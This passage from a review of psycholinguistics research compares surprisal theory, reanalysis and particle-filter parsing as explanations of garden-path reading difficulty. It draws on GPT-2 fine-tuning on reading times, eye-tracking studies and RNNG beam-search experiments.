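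The gap does not depend much on how the reading times are analyzed. Reading times have a long tail of very slow responses, so Huang and colleagues also analyzed the logarithms of the times to reduce the tail's influence. This cut the estimated human effects by about half, but they were still 3 to 27 times the predicted effects across the constructions tested, compared with 5 to 31 times before.

The experiment also included agreement errors, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working". These slowed readers by 57 ms, much less than the MV/RR and NP/Z sentences did, even though the garden-path sentences are grammatical. Reanalysis could explain this, since a sentence with an agreement error has no correct parse for readers to rebuild. But Huang and colleagues point out that readers may have taken the errors for typos, so this comparison is only weak evidence for reanalysis.

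Readers also did not always recover from the wrong parse. After the ambiguous MV/RR sentences, they answered questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 78% after the unambiguous versions. The extra reading time therefore includes many cases in which readers failed to repair the parse or never tried to.

### A model trained to fit

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any neural language model could produce surprisal high enough to match these reading times. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Huang and colleagues' reading times, adjusting its probabilities until its surprisal predicted those times better.

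The procedure estimated the conversion rate from words outside the critical regions, used it to predict reading times for the whole sentence, and then changed the model to reduce the errors. In early attempts, the errors fell because the model's surprisal on ordinary words fell, which raised the conversion rate and inflated the predictions for garden paths. Yoshida and colleagues prevented this by penalizing changes in the rate. They also tested each model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not appeared in its training.

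On the word after the disambiguating one, the smallest version of GPT-2 improved as follows:

| Construction | Share of human effect before fine-tuning | Share after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

The fine-tuned model also ranked the three constructions in the same order as human readers. Training on one construction improved the predictions for the other two, so the model had not just memorized a separate correction for each. Fine-tuning also improved its predictions of reading times for ordinary stories and articles. The model became worse at predicting words, with perplexity on one set of stories rising from 53 to 80, but its scores on a test of grammatical knowledge barely fell.

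Yoshida and colleagues also tried their method on a difficulty that surprisal theory isn't expected to explain, because a method that can fit anything would prove little. They chose the slow reading of the verb in relative clauses such as "the banker that the lawyer irritated". Many researchers attribute this slowdown to memory, because the reader has to retrieve "the banker" from further back. The best fine-tuned model, GPT-2 large, reached only 22% of the human effect, and the training usually made predictions for ordinary text worse. This is some evidence that the garden-path result reflects something about predictability, but it is only one failure, and with more training data the models might fit this effect too.

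### Can surprisal theory be wrong?

Yoshida and colleagues concluded that their own success exposed a problem for surprisal theory. According to the theory, some probability distribution predicts reading difficulty, but the theory doesn't define what makes a distribution count as the reader's expectations. If researchers may train a model in any way they like, they may always be able to build one that fits, and then no reading times could refute the theory. Van Schijndel and Linzen had warned about this circularity in 2021, when it was still hypothetical.

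One remedy is to restrict the training, for instance by requiring that the probabilities come only from ordinary text, perhaps in the amounts a person encounters. The fine-tuned GPT-2 would fail that requirement because it was trained on the kind of reading times it was supposed to explain.

The other remedy is to claim that the theory's parses exist in the reader's brain, with different strengths. Evidence from the brain could then count against the theory. Surprisal and reanalysis would also become rival explanations, because a reader who already holds the right parse doesn't need to build it later. Without that claim, the two are compatible, since surprisal could describe how much a reader's beliefs have to change and reanalysis could be how the reader changes them.

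The fine-tuning result refutes one argument against surprisal theory, that because language models have repeatedly underpredicted garden-path difficulty, no language model can predict it correctly. It doesn't show that readers have the fine-tuned model's expectations. Showing that would require the model's probabilities to predict something they were not trained on, such as eye movements.

### Forward reading and rereading

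Self-paced reading and the Maze task each record a single response time for each word, and neither lets the participant go back. That time includes recognizing the word, fitting it into the sentence and any mental repair. An average slowdown of 200 ms could mean that every reader slowed down by 200 ms, or that a third of them slowed down by 600 ms and the rest did not slow down.

Eye tracking can separate these cases. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read the same garden-path sentences, displayed whole. The researchers divided the trials by where the eyes went after first landing on a word. When the eyes moved on to the right, they recorded the time spent on the word as forward reading time, and when the eyes moved back, they measured go-past time, which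 is the time from first reaching the word to moving past it, including any rereading.

They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, from models ranging from small recurrent networks to transformers with 12 billion parameters. As before, the conversion rates came from filler sentences, with a separate rate for each measure. The table gives the effect of ambiguity at the disambiguating word, averaged across the three constructions.

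| Measure | Human effect | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Frequency of moving back | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Go-past time when the eyes move back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted roughly the right slowdown when readers kept going, but less than a tenth of the extra time when they went back. The gap was even wider on the next word, where the human go-past effect was 584 ms and the highest prediction was 29 ms.

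GPT-2's predictions match forward reading less closely than the averages suggest. The human effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 ms. In MV/RR sentences, forward reading slowed by 33 ms on the word after the disambiguating one, three times what GPT-2 predicted. This threefold error is still small compared with the errors for rereading.

Timkey and colleagues then tested whether the underprediction came from assuming that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, since very surprising words might slow readers far more than a straight line predicts. If surprisal alone determines difficulty, two words with the same surprisal should be equally hard, whatever the shape of the curve. So they matched disambiguating words with filler words that had similar surprisal and stood at similar points in the sentence. After words with 12 to 15 bits of GPT-2 surprisal, go-past time on the next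 word averaged 802 ms in filler sentences and 1,840 ms in ambiguous garden-path sentences. Any curve that fit the garden-path times would therefore greatly overpredict the filler times. Differences in word length and frequency did not account for the gap.

This rules out every monotonic function of these models' surprisal, meaning every rule under which difficulty never falls as surprisal rises. It does not rule out an explanation based on different probabilities, because a model like Yoshida and colleagues' could give the disambiguating words much more surprisal, and they would then no longer be matched with the same filler words.

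Better language models are unlikely to supply those probabilities. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects. Limiting the models' memory didn't help either. Two models that dropped some of the preceding words at random, as a person might forget them, underpredicted rereading about as badly as the rest, and so did RNNGs that kept only a few parses.

### Weighing the two results

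Yoshida and colleagues found probabilities that come close to predicting the total slowdown in self-paced reading. Timkey and colleagues found that ordinary models' probabilities already come close to predicting the slowdown in forward reading. One set of probabilities probably cannot predict both slowdowns.

Fine-tuning multiplied GPT-2's predicted effect by about 4 for NP/S, 5 for NP/Z and 10 for MV/RR. If its surprisal differences grew by similar factors and the conversion rate for forward reading stayed the same, the forward prediction would rise from 12 ms to roughly 50 to 120 ms, while readers slowed by 17 ms. This is an inference, since neither group tested a fine-tuned model on eye movements. Re-estimating the conversion rate for the new model might also lower it, but that would probably shrink the predictions for rereading too.

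If the inference holds, the eye-tracking study is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that the theory is at fault. A model that fails everywhere may just have the wrong probabilities, but that explanation is less likely when the same probabilities predict forward reading of a word and fail to predict rereading after it. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal reflects the effort of recognizing a word, and perhaps of fitting it into the sentence when that goes smoothly, while rereading reflects a separate process that begins when fitting it in fails.

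A statistical model from earlier in the year also suggests that garden paths cause large slowdowns on only some trials. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, combined data from six experiments that used eye tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task. Their model treats each trial as one of several kinds, depending on whether the reader was paying attention, was misled, and attempted a repair. It estimates that being misled adds only 11 to 18 ms by itself, while a mental repair, made without looking back, adds 441 to 494 ms. The model predicted held-out data far better than GPT-2 surprisal did, and adding surprisal to it helped slightly. Some of its advantage over surprisal may come from separating fast trials from much slower ones, whatever causes the slow ones.

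Surprisal theory may still be able to explain this result. In the trials where readers moved forward, they may still have had the right parse in mind, so the disambiguating word was only mildly unexpected. In the other trials, they may have lost that parse and found the word much more surprising. An ordinary language model can't show this difference, because it gives a word in a particular sentence the same probability every time.

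## Levy's explanation: readers keep only a few analyses in mind

Levy's 2026 explanation builds on the idea that some readers lose the right parse before they need it. Levy had accepted much earlier that surprisal does not predict reading difficulty well in sentences that strain memory. For example, people read the verb slowly in relative clauses such as "the banker that the lawyer irritated". According to surprisal theory, "irritated" should be fairly easy, because the earlier words limit which verbs are likely. Levy and Gibson (2013), in *Surprisal, the PDC, and the primary locus of processing difficulty*, wrote that they knew of no theory based purely on experience of language that solved this problem, and were not sure how to develop one. Levy (2013), in *Memory and surprisal in human sentence comprehension*, described a similar failure in Russian, where each phrase placed before the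 verb of a relative clause made the verb slower to read, although it should have made the verb more predictable.

*Lossy-Context Surprisal* (Futrell, Gibson and Levy, 2020) revised the theory to allow for forgetting. A word's difficulty became its surprisal given the reader's memory of the context, which may be missing some words. *Lossy Context Surprisal Predicts Task-Dependent Patterns in Relative Clause Processing* (McCurdy and Hahn, 2024) found that this could explain both places where readers slow down in relative clauses. When the model kept 60% of the preceding words, it predicted the slowdown at "the" found in Maze experiments, and when it kept only 20%, it also predicted the slowdown at the verb. But forgetting words does not seem to explain garden paths, since models that dropped words at random still badly underpredicted rereading in the eye-tracking study.

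### How a particle filter parses a sentence

For garden paths, Levy limits the number of parses a reader can hold. A particle filter represents a reader's beliefs by a fixed number of particles, each of which holds one parse of the words so far. Several particles can hold the same parse, and the share of particles that hold it stands for its probability. After each word, the algorithm goes through three steps:

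1. **Weight.** It gives each particle a weight according to how probable that particle's parse made the new word.
2. **Resample.** It draws a new set of particles at random from the old set, with replacement. It tends to draw heavy particles several times and may not draw light ones at all.
3. **Reset.** It gives all the new particles equal weight.

A parse that disappears in the second step cannot come back, and the right parse can disappear by chance alone. If one particle in 20 holds the right parse and the new word fits every parse equally well, the chance that 20 random draws all miss that particle is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

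In *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing* (2008), Levy, Reali and Griffiths built a parser of this kind and tested it on "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." With 20 particles, 83% of runs still had a workable parse at "kitchen", but only 17% had one at "tripped". In the other runs, the word fit none of the remaining particles. They attributed the difficulty to this parse failure.

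They used the particle filter to explain digging-in effects, the finding that garden paths get harder as the ambiguous stretch gets longer. "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true" seems worse than "Tom heard the gossip wasn't true", although "about the neighbors" gives little evidence about which parse is right. In some theories, this happens because a favored parse grows stronger the longer the reader holds it. A particle filter can produce the effect without that mechanism, because each extra word brings another round of resampling, which may discard the right parse.

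Levy and colleagues tested this by asking 32 people to rate the difficulty of sentences from 0 to 10. As the model predicted, the long ambiguous sentences got the worst ratings. Length added more difficulty to ambiguous sentences than to unambiguous ones. This effect was reliable for NP/S sentences like the gossip example, but less clear for NP/Z sentences. Because people rated each sentence after reading all of it, the ratings do not show whether the disambiguating word took longer to read.

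### Why fewer parses mean more surprisal

The 2008 model counted failures but did not address whether a reader who avoids failure should also slow down. In their paper on particle filters, Maina-Kilaas and Levy answered this question by studying expected surprisal, a word's average surprisal over many readers who each hold their own random set of parses. They proved that this average is higher than a fully parallel reader's surprisal whenever the parses give the word different probabilities. Using approximation and simulation, they showed that the increase is greatest for words that favor the dispreferred parse.

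They illustrated this with a word that has a probability of 0.004 under parse 1 and 0.5 under parse 2. In a misleading context, parse 1 has a prior probability of 0.8, so the word comes as a surprise. In a helpful context, parse 1 has a prior of only 0.2. A fully parallel reader in the misleading context gives the word a probability of

0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1032

which is a surprisal of 3.28 bits. Now suppose that repeated resampling has left each reader with a single parse. Then 80% of readers hold parse 1 and find that the word has 7.97 bits of surprisal, while the other 20% hold parse 2 and find that it has 1 bit. The average is

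0.8 × 7.97 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.57 bits

The same calculation for the helpful context completes the table:

| Reader | Misleading context | Helpful context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds both parses | 3.28 bits | 1.32 bits | 1.96 bits |
| Holds one parse | 6.57 bits | 2.39 bits | 4.18 bits |

The difference in surprisal between the contexts, which represents the garden-path effect, has more than doubled, although the word's average probability has not changed. In the misleading context, 80% of single-parse readers give it 0.004 and 20% give it 0.5, which still averages 0.1032. Average surprisal rises because the negative logarithm is convex: its curve gets steeper as probability approaches zero. Compared with the fully parallel reader's surprisal, the word's surprisal is 4.69 bits higher for readers left with the wrong parse but only 2.28 bits lower for those left with the right one.

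Each round of resampling moves readers some way from the first row of the table toward the second. For a reader with N particles, Maina-Kilaas and Levy approximate the increase from one round as

increase ≈ (standard deviation ÷ mean)² ÷ 2N

where the standard deviation and mean are those of the word's probability across the reader's parses. (The result is in natural-log units, and dividing it by 0.69 gives bits.) The ratio is large when the parses disagree about the word and the favored ones make it improbable, which is the situation at a disambiguating word. With more particles the increase shrinks, and under full parallelism it vanishes.

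In this example, a reader with 25 particles gains about 0.11 bits per round in the misleading context and less than 0.01 in the helpful one, so reaching the second row of the table takes many rounds. Resampling works like genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a small population or dies out by chance. Maina-Kilaas and Levy use a formula from population genetics to estimate how long this takes. With 25 particles and a starting split of 0.8 to 0.2, only one parse is left after about 25 rounds, or 25 more words.

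The derivation assumes that the added words carry no information about which parse is right or what word comes next. Real words usually carry some, so the result describes extra difficulty on top of what a fully parallel model would predict for the longer sentence. The results also come from proofs and simulations, without a fit to reading times. They establish the direction of the change in surprisal, but not that the change is large enough to match the difficulty human readers have.

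If even one reader is left with only a parse that gives the next word zero probability, as the wrong parse did with "remained" in the toy lamb sentence, the expected surprisal is infinite. The model therefore needs either to assign a small probability to seemingly impossible words or to include an account of what readers do when parsing fails.

### Looking for digging-in effects during reading

Part of Maina-Kilaas and Levy's account is that readers resample after every word. At the end of the particle filter paper, they say this is probably wrong if longer ambiguities do not make the disambiguating word slower to read.

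Maina-Kilaas and Levy looked for the effect themselves in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026). They used NP/Z sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", which they lengthened by adding "for hiring" after "policy". They compared predictions from 16 language models with data from 167 people who did the Maze task and 225 who did self-paced reading.

Both experiments produced clear garden-path effects, which the models underpredicted as usual. In the Maze task, the ambiguity slowed people by about 450 ms, and the models predicted about 155 ms. But neither experiment gave reliable evidence that the effect grew with length.

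The garden-path effect tended to be larger after a long ambiguity when the disambiguating word ended the sentence. When more words followed, as in "changed for a second time", the effect tended to be smaller after a long ambiguity, as the language models predicted. None of these trends in the human data was statistically significant. Readers often slow down at the end of a sentence, perhaps to put its meaning together, so reading times on the last word are hard to interpret. The experiments revisit a 2004 self-paced reading study by Tabor and Hutchins, which always put the disambiguating word last.

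Comparing reading times with the language models' predictions tests the particle filter more directly, because it concerns difficulty beyond what a fully parallel reader would have. If resampling adds to that difficulty at every word, the models' shortfall should be larger after long ambiguities. But with sentence-final words left out, the models underpredicted Maze times on the ambiguous sentences by no more after long ambiguities (513 ms) than after short ones (522 ms). In self-paced reading, the shortfalls were 59 ms after long ambiguities and 63 ms after short ones.

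This may be only weak evidence against resampling, because the predicted effect could be tiny. In the example with 25 particles, the garden-path effect grows by about 0.1 bits per added word. At 2 ms per bit, the rate from recent self-paced reading, two extra words would add less than half a millisecond. Even at the 12 ms per bit that Wilcox and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 in the Maze task, they would add only 2 or 3 ms. Neither experiment could detect differences that small. A stronger disambiguating word or a different number of particles could produce a larger effect, but Maina-Kilaas and Levy do not estimate either for real readers.

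Levy could also drop the assumption that readers resample after every word. Levy and colleagues had already suggested in 2008 that a reader might resample only when the weights become very unequal. Words that fit every parse equally well leave the weights equal, so they would not trigger resampling, and the length of the ambiguity would matter little. Garden-path effects would still be larger than under full parallelism, because limiting the number of parses raises expected surprisal even before any resampling.

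### Forcing a model onto the wrong parse

The particle filter may still leave garden-path effects too small. Timkey and colleagues tested this in their May 2026 paper on limiting the number of parses, using RNNGs, whose explicit parses a researcher can count and remove. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable parses instead of sampling them, and varied the number kept after each word from 1 to 1,000. They trained their main models on 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads, and tested them on the garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' experiment.

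Predicted effects were largest when the models kept 2 to 10 parses, and smallest when they kept only one. With one parse, the models parsed so badly that the disambiguating word was about equally surprising in the ambiguous sentence and the control. With 2 to 10 parses, they could usually parse the control but tended to lose the right parse of the ambiguous sentence. This supports the mechanism Levy proposed, but even the largest predicted effects were orders of magnitude smaller than the effects in human readers.

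The predicted effect may have been too small because the models didn't lose the right parse often enough. To find the largest effect that losing it could produce, Timkey and colleagues sorted the 1,000 parses of each ambiguous sentence by hand and computed surprisal from only those that fit the wrong analysis. In the lamb sentence, this meant keeping only the parses with "fed" as the main verb. For comparison, they also made sure that the right parse was always available, because the models often lacked it even with 1,000 parses. Forcing the models onto the wrong parse made the predicted effect larger, but still far too small.

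Timkey and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the probability of the disambiguating word under the wrong parse. With "fed" as the main verb, "remained" is ungrammatical, yet the RNNGs still assign it too high a probability. Timkey and colleagues argue that a particle filter would not help, because it changes which parses the reader holds but not the next word's probability under each parse. The same limit applies in the illustrative example, where the word's surprisal would be 7.97 bits if every reader in the misleading context held parse 1, and losing more parses could not raise it.

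They also found that surprisal predicted reading times for ordinary filler sentences better when the models kept more parses, though keeping more than about 25 helped little. If readers have one fixed limit, the same number of parses should give both the best predictions for ordinary sentences and the largest garden-path effects. The two numbers were different, and neither produced garden-path effects close to the size of those in human readers.

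### What reply remains open to Levy

Levy could answer that an RNNG's probabilities differ from a reader's. Timkey and colleagues trained their models on sentences parsed by another program, whose mistakes may have led the models to treat impossible structures as merely rare. For a person who takes "fed" as the main verb, "remained" may be much less probable than it is for an RNNG. Maina-Kilaas and Levy set no lower limit on that probability, and lowering it increases surprisal for every reader who has lost the right parse.

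The probability would have to be extremely low, though. Even if every reader had lost the right parse, the 300 ms slowdown in Huang and colleagues' data would require about 150 bits of surprisal, which is a probability of about 2^-150. If only some readers had lost it, the surprisal would have to be higher. Readers see typos and grammatical mistakes far too often to consider them that unlikely.

A better reply is to treat parse failure as a separate source of difficulty. Levy and colleagues came close to this in 2008 by measuring difficulty as how often the parser failed. They also suggested that a reader whose parses have become too alike might create new ones by altering the old, and that this might help explain reanalysis. On this view, readers who still hold the right parse slow down a little, as surprisal predicts, while readers who have lost it spend much longer building another. That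 fits the eye-tracking results, where surprisal came close to predicting forward reading but not rereading. Timkey and colleagues allow for a similar combination, in which a model with few parses predicts the ordinary difficulty of each word and a sudden jump in surprisal signals that repair is needed.

This reply would keep limited parallelism but give up the single-stage model. The particle filter would explain which readers get stuck, and reanalysis would explain most of the slowdown. Surprisal would no longer be a causal bottleneck, because reading time would also depend on how the reader finds a new parse.

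The theory would then need a way to predict how long the repair takes. One candidate is syntactic belief update, Zhou and colleagues' measure of structural change. Of the measures they compared, only this one ranked the three constructions in the same order as human readers did. It fit best when it gave more weight to changes among the most probable parses, and they suggest this may be because readers do not keep the improbable ones in mind. But the measure still underpredicted the size of the effects, even when they fitted it directly to the garden-path reading times. It was also no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences of the same type readers would find hardest.
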